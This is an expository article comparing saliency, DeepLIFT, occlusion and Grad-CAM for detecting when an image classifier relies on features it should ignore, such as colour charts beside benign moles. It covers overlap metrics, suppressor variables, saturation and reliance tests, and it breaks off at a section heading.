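# How well saliency, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Grad-CAM locate image features a classifier should ignore

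## Attribution maps and features a classifier should ignore

An attribution map gives each pixel or cell of an image a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output of a machine-learning model. Engineers and researchers often use these maps to check whether an image classifier depends on features it should ignore, such as a hospital's metal tag on an X-ray or the grass behind a cow. Saliency, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Grad-CAM are four common methods of computing attribution maps. They can give different maps for the same model and image, and an unreliable map can make a sound model look faulty or hide a real fault.

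Attribution is narrower than explanation in general. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. The survey distinguishes this from causal analysis, which examines how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. Reliance is a causal quantity, because it measures how much a model's output changes when someone changes, removes or adds a feature. An attribution score at best estimates reliance, and the survey lists confusing the two as a major source of misreading in high-stakes uses.

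### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each class it can recognise. Most of the classifiers used to study these four methods are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a filter, which is a small grid of learned weights, across the image and computes how strongly the pixels at each position match it. The resulting grid of responses is called a feature map.

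The network in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. The first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, then keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, producing 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 cells. Four more convolutional layers process the maps in the same way, ending with 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells. Early layers respond to edges and corners, and late layers respond to whole objects such as dogs and keyboards. One late feature map responded to the grass in the background of the photographs and not to the objects in front of it. That alone does not show that the network used grass to choose a label, since later layers can give a feature map little or no weight.

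The final layers combine these cells into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each class's logit, exp(*S_c*) for class *c*, by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit to the probability, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

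The gradient of a logit contains one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the logit changes as that value increases slightly while the others stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

### What each of the four methods measures

Simonyan and colleagues proposed saliency in the same paper. It takes the size of the gradient at each pixel, which measures how much a tiny change there would affect the logit. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a baseline, a reference input that is often all black, and divides the difference between the two outputs among the pixels. Occlusion measures how the output changes when a patch of the image is covered, which Zeiler and Fergus did with a grey square. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell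 and colleagues, 2016) presented a method that works on a late convolutional layer, often a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, and shows which cells support the class.

Saliency, DeepLIFT and occlusion measure different quantities, which can diverge even when the classifier's score is just a weighted sum of pixel values. For such a score, saliency returns the absolute value of a pixel's weight, whatever the pixel's value. DeepLIFT returns the weight times the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline. Occluding that one pixel returns the weight times the difference between the pixel's value and the fill value that replaces it. A black pixel with a large weight therefore gets a large value from saliency, but zero from DeepLIFT with a black baseline or from occlusion with a black fill.

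### Coloured patches beside benign moles

An irrelevant region is a part of an image that people have marked because it should not affect the label. A well-studied example is in the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) public archive of skin photographs, which many groups use to train cancer classifiers. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) points out that about half of the benign images contain a colourful patch, while none of the malignant ones do. The patches are colour calibration charts. *Correcting Classification* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2021) uses a version of the archive to compare all four attribution methods before and after fine-tuning. In that version, patches appear in 9,209 of 19,370 benign images. Benign images make up about 89% of the whole collection and 100% of the images with a patch.

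A chart carries no information about the mole beside it. A classifier that treats the chart as a sign of a benign mole is never wrong on this dataset, but it would fail on a melanoma photographed next to a chart. Such a feature is called a shortcut, meaning an irrelevant feature that predicts the label in the training data and that the model has learned to use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) add in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a shortcut helps on test images from the same source as the training images and fails on images from elsewhere. Ordinary test accuracy therefore cannot reveal it. In their toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture, and it scored well until the researchers moved the shapes.

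Experiments on the skin images show directly, without an attribution map, that a classifier relied on the patches. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) pasted patches into malignant images and passed them through a standard classifier. The share it recognised as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. When they replaced the patches in benign images with computer-generated skin, the prediction changed to malignant for 21.1% of those images. The rest were still classified as benign, so the classifier had other evidence for most of them. Classifiers can rely on a shortcut to varying degrees, and an accurate map of such a model would show both the patch and the mole.

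### Unused, shortcut or suppressor

A model may ignore an irrelevant region, use it as a shortcut, or use it as a suppressor, which is a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps the model cancel noise in features that do.

A correct map leaves a region dark if it is present but unused, and highlights it if the classifier uses it as a shortcut. High attribution on an unused region is a false alarm, and a dark shortcut is a miss. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses a formal version of the first requirement, the Dummy axiom, under which a feature must receive zero attribution if changing it never alters the output, whatever the values of the other features. Neither standard is controversial, but truly unused regions may be less common than they seem. Nauta and colleagues retrained their classifier on images with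 every patch painted out, yet pasting patches onto malignant images still cut the share it recognised from 83.9% to 51.2%. Patches had no predictive value in the training data, and the researchers suspected that they disrupted classification because they were unfamiliar.

People disagree about suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two features. Let *Y* be the label, let *X₂* be a disturbance independent of *Y*, and let *X₁* = *Y* − *X₂*. Neither *Y* nor *X₂* can be determined from *X₁* alone, and *X₂* carries no information about *Y*. But *X₁* + *X₂* equals *Y* exactly, so the best linear model gives both features a weight of 1.

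In a photograph, the disturbance might be the lighting. The brightness of a pixel on a mole depends on both the pigment and the lighting, while plain skin shows only the lighting, so a model can subtract the skin's brightness from the mole's to recover the pigment. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of test images for attribution methods, gives a similar example, in which parts of a background capture the general lighting.

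A suppressor can have a large weight. Haufe and colleagues' second example has one informative feature and one suppressor, with correlated noise in both. The best linear model weights them in the ratio 1 to −*c·s₁/s₂*, where *c* is the correlation of the noise and *s₁* and *s₂* are its standard deviations in the two features. With the variances in their illustration, 0.8 and 0.5, any correlation above about 0.79 gives the suppressor a larger absolute weight than the informative feature, so a saliency map of the model is brightest on the suppressor.

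Whether that is a mistake depends on what the map is meant to show. Haufe and colleagues hold that a non-zero score should imply a statistical association between the feature and the label, because readers will assume one. For example, a doctor who sees plain skin highlighted may reject a sound model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, also count attributions to suppressors as false positives and propose a method to reduce them.

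Chen and colleagues argue that whether an attribution should be true to the model or true to the data depends on its use. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes this as a well-known tension. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of Shapley values, which credit each feature with its average effect as features are added one at a time. The version that queries the model directly worked far better for advising loan applicants on how to lower their predicted risk of default. The version that follows correlations in the data found more of the 40 causal genes in a set of 1,000.

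The second version has a drawback for anyone auditing a classifier. In a model of five-year mortality, it credited body mass index, which was not an input to the model. Haufe and colleagues also list both versions among the methods that can credit suppressors. Requiring every highlighted feature to predict the label by itself excludes too much. As *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes, variables in combination can create information that none shows alone. For example, if two pixels determine a label by whether they match, but neither predicts it alone, a map that met this requirement would highlight neither pixel.

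Highlighting a suppressor seems right if the question is only whether a model relies on a region, but that reliance depends on how the image changes. In Haufe and colleagues' two-number example, changing the disturbance itself moves *X₁* and *X₂* in opposite directions and leaves the output the same, while overwriting *X₂* alone shifts the output by the full amount. Dimming the lamp changes the disturbance, whereas covering the plain skin with a grey square is like overwriting *X₂*. Attribution methods that perturb or differentiate one part of the image at a time detect only the second kind of change. The model does use the region in the sense that changing it alone changes the output.

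A feature that a classifier uses is not necessarily a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) describe a translucent watermark that appears over cats and dogs equally often. A good model may use the watermark's visible parts to subtract it from the animal underneath. Changing the model to ignore the watermark would be unnecessary and might lower its accuracy. They conclude that attribution maps alone cannot distinguish this case from a real shortcut. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) helps explain why. In its two-feature example, the methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero all drew on statistics of the training data, including the correlations between features. Saliency, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Grad-CAM in their usual form use only the model, the image and perhaps a baseline or fill value, so someone has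 to check separately whether the region predicts the label. That check is easy for the skin images, because the patches occur only beside benign moles.

### When the map and the mask disagree

To compare a map with an irrelevant region, researchers encode the region as a mask, a grid with ones where the image is irrelevant and zeros elsewhere. The mask records people's judgement about what the model should ignore, while the map is supposed to show what the model does, so the two can disagree even when both are correct.

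The masks come from different procedures, none of which involves the classifier under test. For the skin images, Rieger and colleagues cut each photograph into segments and kept those whose colour differed strongly from skin. For dog and cat photographs, Bekkemoen and Langseth had a separate network outline the animals and marked everything else as irrelevant. Each procedure reflects a decision about what is relevant to the task. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution to a problem is "in the eye of the beholder", and Rieger and colleagues say that the right reasons for a prediction depend entirely on the practitioner. A calibration chart is easy to rule out, but the background of a pet photograph is harder to judge, since a sofa or a lead may be valid, if weak, evidence about the animal.

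High attribution inside the mask can therefore mean that the model relies on something it should not. It can also be an artifact of the attribution method. In Clark and colleagues' experiments with five other attribution methods, watermarks received high attribution almost regardless of whether they had predicted the class in training. Sometimes the mask is wrong. Nauta and colleagues had to enlarge the published skin masks, which did not always cover the whole patch. Haufe and colleagues warn of a subtler version of this problem, in which experts reject a correct map because the model has found a real pattern they do not yet know about.

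In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book as "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. Saliency highlighted the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. It is hard to tell by eye whether the network used the book in some way or Grad-CAM put the evidence in the wrong place. The chapter leaves the question open because there is no ground truth to compare the maps with.

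A dark region is just as ambiguous, and more dangerous because it looks reassuring. The model may ignore the region, or the method may have failed to detect that the model relies on it. Rieger and colleagues, who train models with a penalty on attribution inside the mask, say their argument assumes "a truthful explanation method". If that assumption fails, the penalty can darken the map while the model continues to use the patch.

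## Measuring how much attribution falls on an irrelevant region

Attribution maps rarely leave a region completely dark, so researchers need a number for how much of a map falls inside the mask. Bekkemoen and Langseth use an overlap score, the share of a map's total absolute attribution that lies in the irrelevant region. Let *a* be a pixel's attribution and *m* its mask value. For one image,

overlap score = Σ *m*·|*a*| ÷ Σ |*a*|

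where both sums run over all the pixels. Bekkemoen and Langseth average this ratio over the test images that have a mask. The score is 0 when all the attribution lies outside the region and 1 when all of it lies inside.

In this invented example, a mask covers the top left 2 by 2 block of a 4 by 4 map.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
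| Row 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The absolute values add up to 8 inside the mask and 20 over the whole map, so the overlap score is 0.40.

The score is a share, so it can fall while the attribution inside the region stays the same. Doubling every value outside the mask lowers it from 0.40 to 8 ÷ 32, or 0.25. Multiplying the whole original map by ten leaves it at 0.40, so the score does not measure how strongly the region affects the output. The score is undefined for a map of zeros, which Grad-CAM can produce because it sets negative values to zero.

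### What a map unrelated to the model would score

A score of 0.40 is hard to interpret without a baseline. A map that scattered its attribution at random would put an average of 0.25 of it in the mask, because the mask covers 4 of the 16 cells. The invented map's score is 1.6 times that chance level.

The comparison changes if the method gives zero to black pixels by construction, as DeepLIFT does with a black baseline. Suppose the six cells with a value of 0 are black. Attribution can then fall only on the other ten cells, four of which are in the mask, so the chance level is 0.40, which is exactly the share the same map gives the region.

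In decoy MNIST, the chance level depends heavily on whether black pixels are counted. The dataset consists of handwritten digits on a black background, with a 4 by 4 square added in each corner. In the training images, the shade of the squares reveals the digit. The squares cover 64 of the 784 pixels, or 8.2% of the image. If a digit covers 150 pixels, the squares make up 64 of the 214 pixels that are not black, or 30%. If 20% of DeepLIFT's attribution fell on the squares, that would be more than twice the chance level for the whole image but well below the chance level for the non-black pixels.

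Black is special only because images usually encode it as 0. Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding of their cat and dog photographs, making white 0, and trained new classifiers that were about as accurate. Before the reversal, a bright watermark had raised the attribution in its area for all five of their methods. It now clearly lowered the attribution there for two of them, Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

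A map can also reflect the image rather than the model. Clark and colleagues therefore scored two reference maps that use no model: the image's pixel values and the output of an edge-detection filter. In both, the watermarks' share of the total exceeded their share of the image area. A region's position can also affect its score. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, note that always pointing at the centre of the image does well in the pointing game, which tests whether a map's highest pixel lies on the object. By the same logic, a method that favours the centre would score below 8.2% on the corner squares whatever the classifier did.

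### Other scores for the same map

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, use the same ratio under the name Attr%, but apply it to a region known to decide the label. They set up the training data so that only an added mark, such as a watermark, predicts the label. A correct map of an accurate classifier should then score close to 1, whereas a low overlap score is the aim when the region is irrelevant. Three scores for the invented map look like this:

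| Measure | Formula | Invented map | Chance level by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap score or Attr% | Σ\|*a*\| in the region ÷ Σ\|*a*\| in the image | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Precision among the top *n* pixels, with *n* = 4 | top *n* pixels that lie in the region ÷ *n* | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Relative importance (RIW) | mean \|*a*\| in the region ÷ mean \|*a*\| in the image | 1.6 | 1 |

Attr% rises with the size of the region and reaches 1 for any map if the region is the whole image. Zhou and colleagues therefore plot it against the region's share of the image, where a random map falls on the diagonal. They also point out that the region must include everywhere a mark could have been. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has it at the bottom, a classifier can identify the second class from the empty strip at the top. If the mask covers only the visible watermark, correct attribution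 to that strip counts as an error.

Top-*n* precision uses only the ranking of the pixels. If the 4 in the corner of the invented map were 400, the precision would still be 0.50, while the overlap score would jump to 0.97. Top-*n* precision is therefore less sensitive to a few extreme values, but it also ignores real differences in strength. Recall, the share of the region's pixels that are among the top *n*, is easier to inflate, since selecting every pixel makes it 1. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, note that precision and recall are equal when *n* is the size of the region. Arras and colleagues use relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy, which closely resemble Attr% and top-*n* precision. They prefer these measures to intersection over union, the number of pixels in both the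 highlighted area and the region divided by the number in either. Intersection over union lowers a map's score for leaving part of an object dark, even if the classifier uses only the other part.

Choosing a single *n* is somewhat arbitrary, so some researchers average over all possible cut-offs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses average precision in an experiment with 8 important pixels and 56 unimportant ones. Average precision adds up the precision at each cut-off, weighted by the gain in recall since the previous one. The more familiar area under the ROC curve tends to be too optimistic when important pixels are this rare. Measures based on rankings also don't distinguish a pixel just outside the region from one on the far side of the image. *XAI-TRIS* uses optimal transport, which can account for how far the attribution would have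 to move to reach the right pixels.

RIW, which Clark and colleagues introduced, is the overlap score divided by the region's share of the image. Their watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, about 12%, so an RIW of 2 corresponds to an overlap score of about 0.24. Dividing by area makes small regions of different sizes easier to compare, but it does not correct for black pixels or strong edges. RIW reaches its maximum when all the attribution falls on the region, and that maximum drops as the region grows. It is about 8.3 for the watermark and 1.7 for a background mask covering 60% of a photograph.

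Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, instead compare the whole map with an ideal one that highlights only the irrelevant feature. They use structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look. For two matching windows with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂,

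SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + *c₁*)(2σ₁₂ + *c₂*) ÷ [(μ₁² + μ₂² + *c₁*)(σ₁² + σ₂² + *c₂*)]

where *c₁* and *c₂* are small constants. The usual version averages this over windows across the image. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high, partly because unrelated natural images scored below 0.005.

That threshold is too low for these maps. An ideal map is black almost everywhere, and two black windows have an SSIM of exactly 1, so even an entirely black map can score well if the feature is small. Adebayo and colleagues provide a more useful comparison by also scoring maps from models that did not rely on the feature. For a hospital tag, these maps still scored above 0.4. The ideal map also assumes that the model uses only the tag, which is rarely quite true.

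### Signs and coarse grids

Taking absolute values mainly affects DeepLIFT and occlusion, because saliency is already an absolute value and Grad-CAM normally has no negative values. Counting only the positive values in the invented map lowers the overlap score from 0.40 to 0.29 (5 ÷ 17).

Negative attribution can be evidence that a classifier relies on a region. A colour chart that pushes a classifier towards "benign" should get negative attribution in a map of the malignant score, and a positive-only map would omit it. A sum of absolute values would count it, but would also accumulate noise whose positive and negative values cancel out in a plain sum.

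Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, tested whether the sign of an attribution is informative. They first fine-tuned the classifier on images with missing patches so that it could handle deletions. They then deleted one patch of each image at a time, recorded how far the logit of the correct class fell, and compared the ranking of patches by drop with their ranking by attribution. For the best methods, signed values matched the drops better than absolute values. Absolute values did better in an older test that deletes more and more of the image using one fixed attribution map. Hesse and colleagues suggest that signs matter more for small changes to an image and sizes matter more for large ones.

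Grad-CAM's coarse grid can lower its overlap score even when the map is correct. If a 14 by 14 map covers an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 256 pixels. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on a tag of 8 by 8 pixels, and the map highlights only the cell that contains it. After enlargement, 64 of the 256 highlighted pixels are in the mask, so the overlap score is 0.25. Smoothing the enlarged map usually lowers the score further. A saliency map of the same classifier could score close to 1, but the difference between the two scores would reflect resolution more than accuracy.

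Shrinking the mask to the grid does not fully solve this, because marking every cell that the tag touches makes the region at least four times as large and raises the share of attribution it would receive by chance. Large masks are less affected, since only the cells along their edges mix relevant and irrelevant pixels.

### Which output to attribute

Attribution methods are comparable only if their maps explain the same number, such as the score for one class. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires this in its comparisons, since otherwise the maps may differ only because they explain different numbers. For an irrelevant feature, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the feature and explaining the class it is associated with in training. For the colour charts, this is the benign class.

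The remaining choice is between the logit and the probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how their gradients are related. With two classes, probabilities *p₁* and *p₂* and logits *z₁* and *z₂*, their result becomes

gradient of *p₁* = *p₁p₂* × (gradient of *z₁* − gradient of *z₂*).

When the classifier is confident, *p₁p₂* is very small (about 0.01 at a probability of 99%), so the gradient almost vanishes. For saliency, this factor cancels out of a single image's overlap score, at least with two classes, because it shrinks every pixel equally. It doesn't cancel for occlusion, which measures actual drops in the output. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives an example with two redundant cues, where removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss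 of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

If a patch raises the benign and malignant logits by the same amount, a map of the benign logit highlights the patch even though the probabilities do not change. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) produces this effect deliberately by altering a network to add the same term to every logit, one that depends on a corner of the last feature maps. Grad-CAM maps of the logits then fail to locate a soccer ball, while maps of the probabilities do not change.

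Hesse and colleagues compared maps of logits with maps of probabilities on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and found that the probability maps were less correct for almost every method. This is good evidence for logits, although their test measures correctness against drops in the logit, which may favour logit maps. Yang and colleagues' results from the same year are more mixed. They trained classifiers to respond to a hidden trigger pattern and checked whether the maps highlighted it. Grad-CAM and a related method did better with probabilities, methods that add up gradients along a path from a baseline did better with logits, and simple gradient methods varied. Lerma and Lucas had recommended nearly the opposite, with logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for the path methods.

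Later support for logits comes mostly from outside image classification. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes the logits of language models because the signal through the softmax vanishes for confident predictions, and *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* uses log-odds for a similar reason. Both papers argue for the choice, but neither repeats Hesse and colleagues' image test. For a two-class problem such as classifying the skin images, the difference between the two logits is probably the best target. It equals the log-odds, so it does not flatten at high confidence, and anything added equally to both logits cancels.

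### Checking reliance without a map

Anyone who already suspects that a classifier relies on a particular feature can change that feature and count how many predictions change. This measures reliance directly, so it can also be used to check whether an attribution map is right.

Adebayo and colleagues do this by adding the feature. Let *j* be the class that the feature accompanies in training. They take images without the feature that the model does not assign to *j*, add the feature, and record the share that the model now assigns to *j*:

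spurious score = P(prediction with the feature = *j*, given that the prediction without it ≠ *j*).

They count a model as reliant if its score is above 0.85 for any tested feature, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for all features and classes. These thresholds select clear cases for experiments, and many real models would fall in between. The drop that Nauta and colleagues measured after pasting patches into malignant images amounts to a spurious score of about 0.78, if no image's prediction changed in the opposite direction. Their classifier would score below the 0.85 threshold, though it clearly relied on the patches.

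Removing a feature can fail to show that a model relies on it if the model has a second cue for the same class. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that responds if either of two inputs is active. When both are active, removing one changes nothing, so each input looks useless when tested alone. The predicted label can also stay the same after much of the evidence for it is removed, as the fall in log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 shows, so it helps to record the change in the logit as well as the label.

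Both kinds of edit can also change a prediction for the wrong reason. A pasted patch may cover part of the mole. One can control for this simply by pasting a neutral shape of the same size in the same place. A painted-over area may look unlike anything in the training images. Yang and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they add the trigger themselves and can restore the original pixels.

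Randomising the feature keeps the images closer to the training data while breaking its link with the label. Bekkemoen and Langseth gave the corner squares in their test digits random shades. A classifier trained on the original squares reached only 72.5% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for one trained on plain digits. Yet its saliency overlap score was 0.080, slightly below the squares' 8.2% share of the image. Comparing the score with the area therefore did not reveal that the classifier's reliance on the squares had lowered its accuracy.

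These checks work only for features that someone has thought to test. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody can realistically anticipate every artifact in a dataset, which is why people look for artifacts in attribution maps.

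## Gradient saliency and its known weaknesses

Saliency is the simplest of the four methods and the only one that needs no baseline, fill value or choice of layer. To compute a map for class *c*, the software runs an image *I₀* through the network to get the logit *S_c*, then finds its gradient, which has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative and keep the largest of the pixel's three:

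*M_ij* = max over colour channels *k* of |∂*S_c* ÷ ∂*I_ijk*|, evaluated at *I₀*

If a pixel's derivatives are 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, its saliency is 0.5, the largest absolute value. Some implementations add up the absolute values instead, which gives 0.8. Adding the derivatives before taking the absolute value gives 0.2, because the positive and negative derivatives partly cancel.

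Close to *I₀*, the logit is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values, with the gradient as the weights. Simonyan and colleagues therefore took a large derivative to mean that a small change to that pixel would affect the score, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. They entered an object-localisation contest with boxes drawn from saliency maps and got an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked object locations. The maps contained information about where objects were, but a separate colour-segmentation step had to fill in the parts that saliency missed.

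The approximation holds only for small changes, and removing a hospital tag or a colour chart is a large change. Saliency therefore measures the logit's local sensitivity to a pixel, not the pixel's contribution, which is how much of the logit is due to the pixel's current value.

### Saturation

Suppose a model outputs min(1, *x₁* + *x₂*), where *x₁* and *x₂* are the brightness of two corner squares, from 0 for black to 1 for white.

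| *x₁* | *x₂* | Output | Gradient for *x₁* | Gradient for *x₂* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When both squares are bright, the output depends entirely on them, since blacking out both would lower it from 1 to 0. But both gradients are zero because slightly dimming either square does not change the output, an effect called saturation. Saliency highlights the squares when they are black but not when they are bright, so it misses the model's reliance on the feature when the feature is present. DeepLIFT avoids the problem here by comparing the image with a baseline in which the squares are black.

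Real networks can easily compute such a function. Most convolutional networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The model above equals 1 − ReLU(1 − *x₁* − *x₂*), so its gradient is zero when the ReLU's input is negative.

It is less clear how often saturation hides a shortcut in practice. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complain in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that researchers had built new methods on the saturation hypothesis without testing it rigorously. When Bekkemoen and Langseth tested digits with shaded corner squares, the classifier relied on the squares, but their share of the saliency was slightly smaller than their share of the image. Saturation could explain this result, but other explanations are possible.

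A popular refinement called SmoothGrad does little for this problem. It adds random noise to the image *N* times and averages the resulting maps:

SmoothGrad(*x*) = (1 ÷ *N*) Σ *E*(*x* + *gᵢ*)

where *E* is the original map and each *gᵢ* is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. In the two-square model, the averaged gradient is the probability that noise brings *x₁* + *x₂* below 1. If both squares are bright and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 0.2, that probability is about 0.0002. A standard deviation of 0.5 raises it to only 0.08, and noise that strong would make most photographs hard to recognise.

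### Noise on irrelevant backgrounds

Saliency maps usually scatter attribution over the whole image, including plain backgrounds. Kim and colleagues trace much of this to ReLUs. In the backward pass, a ReLU lets the gradient through only if its input was positive. If a background texture activates at least one unit in every layer, the gradient can therefore reach its pixels from the logit, even when the texture hardly affects the decision.

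One study used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether saliency highlights useless pixels. It replaced the top left corner of every training image with a 10 by 10 pixel block of random noise, which covered about a tenth of the image and carried no information about the label. A convolutional network trained on these images was about as accurate as before, but its saliency maps had non-zero values on the block.

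A non-zero gradient on a block the classifier should ignore looks like a false alarm, although a network can respond to an uninformative feature. The gradient means that some tiny change to the block would move the logit, but the movement may be negligible. For example, the function 0.01·sin(1000*x*) never changes by more than 0.02, yet its gradient reaches 10. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use a term of this kind to show that two models can have almost the same loss (the error that training minimises) and very different gradients. A rapidly fluctuating gradient can therefore make a region look important even when replacing the whole region would barely change the logit.

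Kim and colleagues also outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images, then switched off either object or background activations inside the network in random order. Switching off object activations changed the gap between the correct class's score and the next-highest score more. But on visual inspection, the network's filters seemed to keep background features about as often as object features. The gradient on the background may be small in the late layers, but it can grow as the backward pass multiplies it through successive layers.

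RectGrad, a proposed remedy for noisy gradient maps, blocks the gradient at every unit where the activation times the gradient falls below a threshold. In the published comparisons, only the top 2% of units in each layer passed, and the maps had almost no visible background noise. But the threshold removes weak evidence by design, so RectGrad could miss a shortcut with a modest effect.

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, also makes maps patchy. The gradient passes back only to the cell with that response, so the other cells get none by that route, even if their values were nearly as large. This mostly causes misses at individual pixels, since a large region will usually contain some cells that receive gradient.

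Gradient saliency can also highlight sharp borders. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) works out the gradient for a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over the whole image. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine filter positions around it are active. If the filter's weights add up to zero, as they do in many edge detectors, the gradient is zero in an evenly coloured area, where the nine positions are all active or all inactive. At a border, only some are active, and the gradient is usually not zero. A colour chart beside a mole has many sharp borders, so it could stand out in the map even if the filter's weights were random.

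### Grid patterns in convolutional networks and transformers

Many convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by moving a filter two cells at a time, a stride of 2. With a 2 by 2 filter, each cell is then multiplied by only one of the four weights. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 applied to a uniform 16 by 16 image. The gradient is −1 at one pixel in four and 1 at the rest, a regular pattern unrelated to the image. Taking absolute values would hide this pattern, but not one produced by weights of different sizes. The effect roughly averages out over a large mask, but a mark only a few pixels wide may get a high or low score depending on where it falls on the grid.

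Herdt and colleagues tried to remove the pattern at its source. One method changes only the backward pass, averaging each strided layer's gradient with copies shifted by one pixel. Another trains replacement layers that shrink the feature maps smoothly. These layers lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 76.15% to 76.05%.

The maps became smoother, but tests of their accuracy gave mixed results. An insertion test restores the pixels of a blurred image in order of attribution, while a deletion test removes pixels in that order. Higher scores are better for insertion and lower scores are better for deletion. For DeepLIFT maps of the networks' hidden layers, the replacement layers raised the insertion score by 2.1% on average but also raised the deletion score by 11.8%. Changing the backward pass raised the insertion score by 0.8% and the deletion score by 16.2%. Herdt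 and colleagues suggest that the original network may rely on some pixels more than on their neighbours. If so, part of the grid accurately describes the network, and smoothing it away makes the map easier to read but less faithful.

Gradient maps of vision transformers show coarser grids. These networks cut an image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and convert each square into a list of numbers. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses gradients to map which pixels of a training image influenced a later prediction. Its maps for a transformer consistently had a block structure. The paper attributes this to the gradient passing through the conversion step separately for each square.

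Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, identify a further source of instability. A transformer layer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. For a single number, this is *f*(*x*) = *a*(*x*)·*x*, and the derivative has two parts:

*f*′(*x*) = *a*(*x*) + *a*′(*x*)·*x*

The first part is the weight that the layer applies to the current input. The second is how much a small change in the input changes that weight, and it can dominate the gradient even when the weight itself hardly varies. DAVE drops the second part, averages the first over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image, and multiplies the result by the pixel values. Wróbel and colleagues report that DAVE's maps are more stable and precise than those of existing methods.

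The part that DAVE drops could matter for finding shortcuts. Suppose *x₁* is a hospital tag, *x₂* is the rest of the X-ray, and the output is *a*(*x₁*)·*x₂*. The tag affects the output only by changing the weight on everything else, so its whole effect is in the dropped part. If a model used the tag this way, DAVE would produce a clean map that omits the tag.

Results from older convolutional networks may not apply to newer models. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods, including saliency and SmoothGrad, on eight networks. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Gradient-based maps got worse on the Swin Transformer, which Nishankar and colleagues attribute to the model restricting attention to local windows.

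### Leakage to places where the feature is absent

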